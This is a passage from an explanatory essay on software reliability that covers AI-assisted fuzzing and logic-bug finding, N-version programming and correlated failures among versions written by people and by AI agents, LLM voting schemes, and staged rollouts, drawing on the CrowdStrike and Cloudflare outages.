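One of the bugs was in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution should never return a negative number, but when the agent tested this property, it got negative numbers. The function was subtracting two nearly equal quantities, so rounding errors swamped the difference. Nothing crashed, and most of the output looked normal. The agent's fix was wrong, but the researchers wrote another that cut the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted it.

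Other reports were false alarms that more computing could not have settled. For example, the agent noticed that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar. Even the two human judges often disagreed at first about which reports were valid. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It is also unclear how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the packages contain.

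### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from one or more sample inputs, called seeds. It picks a seed, mutates it by flipping bits or deleting and copying pieces, and runs the program on the result while recording which parts of the code run. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise, it discards the input. The fuzzer often repeats this loop thousands of times a second.

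Keeping these inputs greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with DATE, and checks those letters one at a time. A fuzzer that guessed all four bytes at random would need about 4.3 billion tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that begins with D, because that file gets one check further, and then works on the second letter. If it changes one of the four bytes at random on each try and always works from its best file, each letter takes about 1,000 tries and the whole word about 4,000. Most of this advantage disappears if the program compares all four letters in a single step, because a file with three correct letters gets no further than a file with none.

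To fuzz a software library, engineers also need a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs thousands of harnesses continuously. It has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 libraries, according to Sherman and Nagy's *SnakeCharmer*.

### The oracle problem

A fuzzer produces too many results for people to inspect, so it needs an automatic oracle, a way to tell whether a result is wrong. For C and C++ programs, the usual oracle is a crash, which can happen when the program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use. Engineers can add checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes.

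Python programs rarely crash in this way. They report errors through exceptions, and an exception may be the correct response to a bad input. Sherman and Nagy describe one library whose harness ignores an exception as normal and another whose harness reports the same exception as a bug. Their tool works out which exceptions each library is supposed to raise. It found 20 new bugs in 21 libraries.

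In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as a rule that each voter votes only once. A crash detector covers only universal properties. If the deletion job wrongly removes a five-year-old record, the database doesn't crash, so the fuzzer moves on to the next input without reporting a fault.

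matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, discusses a case from a library that searches text for patterns. Given one pattern and the text "zabb", the library matched only the letter "b" when it should have matched the whole text. Another programmer's general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no way to tell that the answer was wrong. matklad recommends comparing the program with a known right answer, for example from a slower and simpler version of the same algorithm. matklad's own fuzzer found the bug, and another one before it, though matklad admits that knowing what to look for made this weak evidence.

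AI agents can now supply some of the missing judgement. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) used them to find 37 distinct bugs in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The bugs included violations of the JavaScript specification as well as memory errors.

### Why each further bug costs more

If one generated input in a million triggers a bug, a fuzzer needs a million inputs on average to find it, and a bug ten times rarer takes ten million. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time may require doubling the machines, and the bug after that may require doubling them again.

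This happens because the extra machines spend most of their time finding the common bugs again. Suppose each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before it. Finding *k* more bugs then takes 2ᵏ times as many inputs, or about 1,000 times as many for ten more bugs and a million times as many for twenty. The likelihood of real bugs doesn't fall so regularly, but Adams's figures from IBM follow a similar pattern.

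Fuzzing finds bugs very quickly in software that nobody has fuzzed before. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs after running two fuzzers for three days each. The researchers did not include programs in OSS-Fuzz, because Google had already fuzzed them for years and a few more days were very unlikely to reveal new bugs. An engineer writing for SemiAnalysis in 2026 describes how a fuzzer for part of LLVM, a widely used compiler, led to five bugs in a few weeks, then took longer and longer to find the next, and the engineer lost interest.

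It would help to know when stopping is reasonable. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, approaches this as an ecologist would approach counting species. If many of the species in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably others that the ecologist hasn't caught yet. In fuzzing, the species can be branches of the code. After *n* inputs, count the branches that exactly one input has reached and call that number *f*₁. The chance that the next input reaches a new branch is then roughly

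*f*₁ / *n*.

With a million inputs and 50 such branches, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is one in 20,000. If every undiscovered bug lies behind a new branch, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is no higher.

The formula for residual risk assumes that the fuzzer picks inputs the same way throughout, but a coverage-guided fuzzer gets better at reaching rare code as it collects seeds. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that the early inputs, from when the fuzzer was worse, make the estimate too low, so an engineer who trusts it may stop orders of magnitude too soon. The paper introduces new estimators to correct for this.

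Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's next input, not to a customer's. Mutated files might almost never trigger a bug that is common in real use. A bug may also occur without the program taking a new branch. If the deletion job counts seven years as 2,555 days, it leaves out the leap days and deletes records a day or two early, but it runs the same lines of code as it does for a correct deletion.

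### The December 2026 comparison

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules, usually without triggering standard alarms. The researchers tested the methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the SQLite database, the zstd and brotli compression programs, and an image library. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that they ran each method three times on each bug.

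In code review, an AI agent reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an informal proof, it tries to argue that the code is correct, and any step it cannot complete points to a possible bug. No proof checker is involved, so this method searches for bugs but does not produce the kind of proof that a proof gate requires. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols that stand for many inputs at once and looks for values that would break a rule. The fourth method was fuzzing, with checks that the AI wrote.

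When the researchers told the model Claude Mythos 5 which rule the program broke, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, code review found 20, symbolic execution found 13 and fuzzing found one. Without that hint, code review found 11 and informal proofs found eight. The hint may also have shown the model where to look, which could explain some of the difference.

Fuzzing succeeded only once partly because of which bugs were chosen. Developers have fuzzed SQLite and zstd for years, so the remaining bugs were mostly ones that fuzzers are bad at finding. Fuzzing does far better where crashes are a good oracle. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a specialised fuzzer with an AI system that reads new code, both of which Google runs on V8. From April to September 2026, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system found 45. Only a quarter of the bugs were the same. Further experiments suggested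 that about 60% were within reach of both tools, leaving many that only one could find.

The logic-bug study is small, and newer models may have memorised some of the old bugs from their training data. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the 316 other bugs that the runs uncovered, 127 of which were neither known nor fixed. AI reviewers also miss bugs. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a colour-conversion function that an AI agent judges secure because the function's safety check looks sound, but one special setting skips the comparison that the check depends on.

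Some of the bugs these methods find matter much more to attackers than to ordinary users. The Rust programming language is meant to guarantee that ordinary code never reads memory the program has already released. Claude found a five-line program that reads such memory, using a compiler fault more than seven years old (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). The program changes an array while still working out which element to use, which few programmers would do by accident. Keles (2026, *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*), who filed more than 500 bug reports in about a month, wonders whether bugs that billions of people have never hit are worth the maintainers' time. Keles still thinks such testing is valuable for security and for finding silent failures.

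### Which misses would a proof repair?

Generator A missed the leap-year fault because it never produced the input that triggers it. The timing of events can also be part of an input. According to the testing company Antithesis, SQLite had a bug from 2010 until 2026 that appeared only when two operations coincided very precisely, and its developers never reproduced it naturally. A proof avoids this kind of miss because it covers every input within its stated limits, but a proof about a program running alone would not have covered SQLite's timing bug. Theorem Labs, a verification company, uses some of the same reasoning in tests by combining property-based testing with partial analysis of the program. It reports that the computing needed to find a bug then grows with the logarithm of the bug's rarity instead of in proportion to it.

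When a test ran the faulty input but the oracle missed the fault, a proof helps only if someone writes a stronger requirement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that certain library functions never crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check on inputs under 64 MB. These proofs cover inputs that a fuzzer would never reach, but a function that returns the wrong answer can still satisfy them.

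The oracle can also have the same mistake as the program. If the test for the deletion job uses the job's date function, it will also turn 29 February 2031 into 1 January 1970, and the test will pass when the job deletes the data. A specification that relied on the same function would be wrong in the same way.

A proof helps least when no one thought of the property. Suppose a court orders the company to keep one customer's records for ten years, and nobody adds this to the specification. The job deletes them after seven years, even though every test passes and the proof is valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Keles expects people to keep finding new properties to check, even in software with formal proofs.

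Trying to write a proof can still reveal a forgotten rule, because the writer has to state their assumptions. In the logic-bug study, informal proofs found eight bugs without a hint about the rule. Comparing two programs can also expose a fault when nobody has thought of the relevant property. If two programmers write the deletion job separately and only one mishandles leap days, the two versions will disagree about a record from 29 February. If both make the same mistake, the comparison will miss it.

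## Do separately written versions fail independently?

Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, because an input that is hard for one programmer is usually hard for others. This was true of programs that students wrote in the 1980s and of programs that AI agents wrote in 2026. Majority voting still prevents many failures, but far fewer than it would if the versions failed independently. Engineers can often make better use of several versions by looking for inputs on which their outputs differ.

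### What voting promises

In N-version programming, separately written programs vote on each answer. The idea comes from computer hardware, where two working copies of a component can outvote a third that has broken. Copies of one program all contain the same faults, so each version needs its own author.

Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, so that knowing one version has failed gives no information about the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two versions fail or if all three do:

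3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When *p* is small, this is about 3*p*². *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which three versions that each fail once in a million uses would together fail about three times in a trillion. By the 3/*n* rule, showing the combined rate directly would take a trillion tests. If engineers could assume independence, they could test each version three million times and calculate the combined rate from the formula.

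### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

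The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

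Students at both universities made the shared mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer that rounds. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programs checked for only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake.

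Voting still helped a great deal. The average group of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. But given the versions' individual failure counts, independent failures would have reduced this to about one in a million.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They argued that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the UCLA group's own experiment with six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

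Knight and Leveson answered these criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They wrote that counting identical faults does not show whether versions fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether its versions failed independently. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had little room to differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose researchers included one of the critics, did test for independence and rejected it. Having the versions vote in groups of three still cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

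Knight and Leveson made the stronger argument about independence, since their critics had no data showing that versions fail independently. A stricter process may well leave fewer faults, but the remaining faults can still cause failures on the same inputs. In another study, by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. If that is typical, testing and voting miss some of the same faults.

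The experiment did not show that voting is useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that it did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the later research in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that several versions can be expected to be more reliable than one, but that researchers disagree about how much more.

### Why separation is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. It considers all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of those programs that fail on it, which is close to zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones. The model treats a company's versions as random picks from this collection.

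The chance that one version fails is the mean of θ over the inputs that occur in real use. Now take two versions and a particular input *x*. Because the company picked them separately, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The last step follows from the definition of variance, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. If failures were independent, the chance that both versions fail would be (mean of θ)² alone. The variance is therefore the amount that dependence adds to this chance, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

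For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and no program fails on the rest.

| Event | Actual probability | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A single version fails | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 0.00028 | 0.000003 |

Overall, the second version has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. But if the first version has failed on an input, that input must be a hard one, so the second version's chance of failing on it is one in ten. Voting among three versions makes the system about 3.6 times as reliable as a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would be more than 300 times as reliable.

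Adding versions to a majority vote helps as long as θ, the share of versions that fail on a given input, stays below one half. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, although five would be enough if versions failed independently. When θ is above one half, voting makes failure on that input more likely. For example, when θ is 0.6, a single version fails 60% of the time, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a vote of enough versions is almost certain to fail.

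Making the versions different on purpose can help. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. They showed that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. In the deletion job, a version that adds seven to the year may delete a record from 29 February on the first night. A version that counts 2,555 days deletes it only a day or two early. If the company requires both versions to agree before deleting a record, this one survives for almost all of the seven years, even though both programs are wrong.

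Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot show that particular versions of a very reliable system fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. The test would seem to support independence even though the pair fails together a thousand times as often as it would if the versions were independent. Demonstrating a very low failure rate therefore takes as long for the voting system as for a single program.

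### When AI agents write the versions

N-version programming used to be expensive because each version needed its own team, but AI agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with 23 models running in five coding agents. Each model attempted the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the same kind of 200-test screening.

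Of these 48 versions, 27 never failed in a million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent. Using a different programming language did not remove the problem, since versions in all three languages shared many of the same failures.

Most of the trouble came from agents calculating the wrong circle. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are often the same, but they can be very different when the points lie almost in a line. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly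 report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

However, hardly any group fails about 131 times. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, apparently because of the circle mistake. Any group with at least two of those versions has a wrong majority on all 419. About 31% of groups do, and almost all the others never fail, so the average is 131. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ on these inputs is 18/48, or 0.375, which is so close to one half that a vote of three lowers the chance of failure only to about 0.31.

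Much of the improvement in the average also came from outvoting a single bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version average. If the company had run 1,000 screening tests instead of 200, it would almost certainly have caught that program, with less work than voting requires. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so anyone who knew in advance which agent was best would have done better with one of its programs than with a typical vote.

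A proof gate would catch the circle mistake, unless an AI had also written the formal specification and made the same mistake there.

### More models and more problems

The anti-missile program is only one task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Five versions that failed independently would have reached roughly 0.95, so voting delivered less than half the gain that independence would have given.

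Voting among versions written by one model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped most, while asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, lower than the 0.98 that the better of the two scored alone.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. The study left out the largest frontier models and problems that were too easy or too hard to compare. Contest problems have unusually clear specifications, so programmers working on ordinary software may share even more misunderstandings.

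It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer were also more likely to do so.

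Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model when AI models answer questions directly instead of writing programs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a simple vote could not identify which one.

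Asking one model the same question many times has a similar limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), *N* votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 votes are worth about two. As the number of votes grows, the majority settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore corrects occasional slips but not a mistake that the model usually makes. (Many deployed copies of one model can fail together for the same reason.)

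### Voting on one small step at a time

Voting is most useful when the right answer is much more common than any wrong one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a long task into steps small enough to make this likely. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves.

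Their system makes a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each vote. The model receives the position of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

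*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

With *p* = 0.999, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the system has a 99.9% chance of finishing all million steps without an error. If it required a lead of only two votes, that chance would be about 35%. In the experiment, the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Voting works well on small steps partly because two calls to the model can easily return exactly the same move, but are much less likely to return the same plan for 1,000 moves. Voting at every step also catches a mistake before later steps build on it, and using a fresh call for each step keeps the model from getting confused by a long history. Longer tasks need little extra voting. With *p* = 0.999, increasing the lead from three votes to four is enough for a task about 1,000 times as long.

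The formula assumes that votes fail independently and that all steps are equally hard. Both assumptions were nearly true of the puzzle. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it got no step wrong both times. But a few steps in the full puzzle were much harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

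The researchers supplied the strategy, and a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle perfectly. The experiment shows that voting can prevent errors in carrying out a known plan. If the strategy had been bad, the votes might have agreed on the wrong move every time.

When a program can check a step directly, the check is better than a vote. Suppose an AI decides each night which records to delete. It could take a vote on each record, but having a program compare the record's stored date with the calendar takes less computation and also catches a mistake that appears in every vote.

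### Using disagreement without a vote

Voting hides useful information if nobody examines the outvoted versions. Judging from the figures in Ron and colleagues' experiment, about 85% of the groups that failed on the 419 inputs included one version with the right answer, which the other two outvoted. An engineer who investigated the disagreement could have found the circle mistake.

Differential testing looks for such disagreements by running two or more versions on many generated inputs and comparing their outputs. If at least one program in a randomly chosen pair of the 48 has the circle mistake, there is a 78% chance that only one does. The mistake affects 419 inputs in a million, so random testing of such a pair would reveal it after about 2,400 inputs on average. The engineer could then fix the fault and use just one version.

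Differential testing can even reveal a mistake that both versions contain. Two of the students' programs mishandled the same straight-line case, but the rest of their code differed, so one failed on 231 inputs and the other on only 37 of those. Comparing their outputs would have exposed the fault on the remaining 194.

Agreement between versions is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of a fault. Some engineers had proposed treating a result as correct whenever two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson pointed out that earlier experiments had done this and so could have missed errors the versions shared. They also cited a report that about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe contained shared faults.

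Versions can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the specification for the deletion job does not say when a record from 29 February expires, one version may choose 28 February and another 1 March. The comparison then reveals a gap in the specification, which a person has to fill. Ron and colleagues found a similar ambiguity about how to compare angles.

A system can also compare the outputs of two versions during real use. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps and slats on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On part of Sweden's railways, signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed.

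The deletion job could follow the same rule and delete nothing unless two versions agree. With the figures in the table above, both versions would fail together on one night in 10,000, compared with 2.8 nights in 10,000 for a vote of three. The company would need one fewer version, but about once every 18 months the two would disagree and a person would have to find out why.

This rule is useful only if stopping is safe. One of Knight and Leveson's critics argued that a voting system fails only when it produces a wrong answer, so a vote without a majority should not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that always stopped would be perfectly reliable. They were clearly right about a flight control system with no backup. For the deletion job, the critic's standard is closer to what the company needs, because keeping an old record for one more night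 does little harm.

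## What can staged rollout and monitoring catch before harm is done?

Tests, votes and proofs are meant to keep a wrong answer from taking effect. Staged rollout and monitoring limit the damage from wrong answers that do take effect. They work well when the harm is visible, quick to appear, reversible and limited in size. Companies that rely on them still suffer large outages, often because a change skipped the stages or because its effects appeared only after the last stage.

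### How each safeguard limits the damage

The company could start with a dry run, in which the deletion job reads the real records every night but only lists the ones it would delete. A dry run deletes nothing, so it can cover every customer at once. However, it cannot reveal problems that begin after a deletion, such as a billing program that crashes when the old record is missing.

The next step is a staged rollout, in which engineers first release the new version to a small group of users or machines, called the canary. Before moving to the next stage, they wait for a period called the bake time and watch health signals, such as crashes, complaints and the number of records deleted. If a signal crosses a set limit, an automatic rollback restores the previous version. The rollback doesn't restore records that the new version deleted, so the company also needs a backup.

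Permission limits apply whatever the program does. The database might refuse to let the job delete more than 500 records a night. If the company always notices a problem within three nights, the job can wrongly delete at most 1,500 records. (A limit like this is also far easier to prove correct than the job itself.)

### What a small release can reveal

Suppose a service handles a million uses a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version for one day. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *n* = 10,000.

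| Fault strikes one use in | Chance that it appears in the first stage | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

The first stage will almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million fault, which will then occur about once a day after full release. By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs three million uses for a 95% chance of seeing it. That takes 300 days at 1% of traffic but only three days at full scale, so a very rare fault will probably first appear after full release. A rollout's advantage over a laboratory test is that its inputs come from real use, but this depends on the first users resembling the rest, and the company's own staff may not.

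These figures also assume that someone notices a single failure. Suppose users complain about one use in 1,000 even when a release has no new fault, so 10,000 uses produce about ten complaints. If the company stops the rollout at 20 complaints, it will raise a false alarm in about one release in 300, but it will catch a fault that adds one complaint per 10,000 uses only about 1% of the time. Even a fault that doubles complaints will set off the alarm only about half the time. A signal that is normally close to zero, such as the count of a particular kind of crash, is much more sensitive.

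If the company notices every failure and stops at the first one, each fault causes one failure before anyone acts, whether it occurs once in 1,000 uses or once in a million.

### Bishop's argument

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) uses this idea to explain why aircraft are far safer than tests of their software can show. Bishop takes one failure in 10,000 hours as roughly the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate. If each airliner had 100 critical systems that failed catastrophically at that rate, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes.

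Bishop gives two reasons for the gap. Dangerous software failures usually don't lead to an accident, because a backup system or the pilot prevents one. Engineers can also remove a fault from every aircraft once it has appeared, so a fixed failure rate poorly describes software that they keep repairing.

In his model, engineers find the cause of a failure with probability *p*_diag and then repair it correctly with probability *p*_repair. The chance that a failure leads to a successful fix is

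*p*_fix = *p*_diag × *p*_repair.

If the fix does not succeed, the fault eventually causes another failure, and the engineers try again with the same chance of success. On average, a fault causes 1/*p*_fix failures before it is gone. With *N* dangerous faults, and a probability *p*_acc that a dangerous failure causes an accident, the expected number of accidents over the whole life of the fleet is at most

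*N* × *p*_acc / *p*_fix.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A frequent fault causes its failures earlier than a rare one, but the expected total is the same. The bound therefore holds even if a wrong specification has led engineers to badly misjudge the failure rate, provided that *N* includes mistakes in the specification. In Bishop's model, the deletion job's problem with records stamped 1970 is one more fault that people can discover and fix.

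Bishop's example is a flight system with one dangerous fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. He sets *p*_fix, the chance that a fix attempted after a failure works, at 0.1, because investigators have to reconstruct each failure from flight recordings. He sets *p*_acc, the chance that a failure causes an accident, at 0.001. If the airlines ground the fleet after each failure until engineers have attempted a fix, the model predicts ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during a three-month repair, while the manufacturer sells ten more units a month, it predicts 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Even in this second case, there is about a 98% chance that the fault never causes an accident.

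Bishop converts the second result into 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years, close to the aviation target of one. He seems to have made a slip, since his formula gives about half as many flying hours as he uses. The corrected rate is about 2.7 per billion hours, further from the target but still far below the 100 per billion he expects without fixes.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. The first passengers fly at the full rate of 100 accidents per billion hours, and later passengers benefit from what those early flights reveal. Bishop acknowledges this problem and notes that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind. He suggests using the model as a fallback in case a claim that the critical code has no faults is wrong.

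The model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, although they often did in Adams's data, and nobody can count *N* directly. The bound is useful only if failures give a warning before they do serious harm. If nobody diagnoses any failures, *p*_fix is zero and the bound is infinite. If every failure is an accident, *p*_acc is 1 and the model predicts at least one accident for each fault.

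### When the harm appears too late

Wrongly deleting a customer record produces no error message, so the company learns of the loss only when somebody looks for the record. Suppose a deletion job handles 1% of customers in its first week and wrongly deletes 50 records, and that people look for one record in 1,000 in any week. The chance that anyone notices that week is below 5%, so the company will probably expand the rollout. At full scale, the job wrongly deletes 5,000 records a week. Somebody will probably look for one of them within a week, and the company can then restore all the missing records from a backup.

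Now suppose nobody looks at these records until an audit two years later, and the company keeps backups for 90 days. By then the job has wrongly deleted 520,000 records, and the backups contain only the last 64,000 or so. The rest are lost even though all the safeguards were in place, because their backups expired before the audit.

If there is no backup, even an immediate alarm comes too late for the first customers. The staged rollout can still protect the others, but only if the job can harm one customer without harming the rest. If all customers share one database and the job corrupts it, a release to one customer in a hundred can harm everyone.

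Some faults appear only on a particular date or during an unusual event. A job released in June 2027 that fails only on 29 February will pass every stage of the rollout, then fail for all customers on the same night in 2028.

The company can change the job to make the safeguards work better. For example, the job could hide old records for a year before erasing them, so that mistakes can be reversed during that year. That will not help if the audit comes after two years, but checking each night's deletions against the calendar would reveal most mistakes by the next morning.

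### Changes that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It released new versions in stages, starting with its own staff, but according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it did not stage its frequent updates to the rules for detecting attacks. It treated these updates as data, not code. On 19 July 2024, one of them made the software read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then.

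CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why earlier checks missed the fault. The tests, and the four earlier updates of this type, accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. The new update was the first to use that value, so the good record of the earlier ones gave no warning. Staging works best against harm that is immediate and obvious, as this crash was. If the first stage had contained one in every thousand of those machines, about 8,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike has since added stages to its rollouts, with a waiting period after each.

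Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025. Its machine-learning system for identifying bots reads a file that the company rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). A database change more than doubled the file's size, pushing it over a fixed limit and causing the software that handled traffic to fail.

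An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first customer errors, but engineers took almost three more hours to stop the bad files. A gradual rollout contributed to the delay. Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, so the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack, particularly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too.

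Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a second system that did not roll out changes gradually. Switching it off caused an outage that affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

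CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sent some updates through fast channels that skipped staged rollout, because attackers change their methods quickly. The faults were accidental, but staged rollout would have contained them. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged rollout and automatic rollback to most such changes. It expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, and its software now keeps using the old file if it cannot read the new one.

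### When users like the fault

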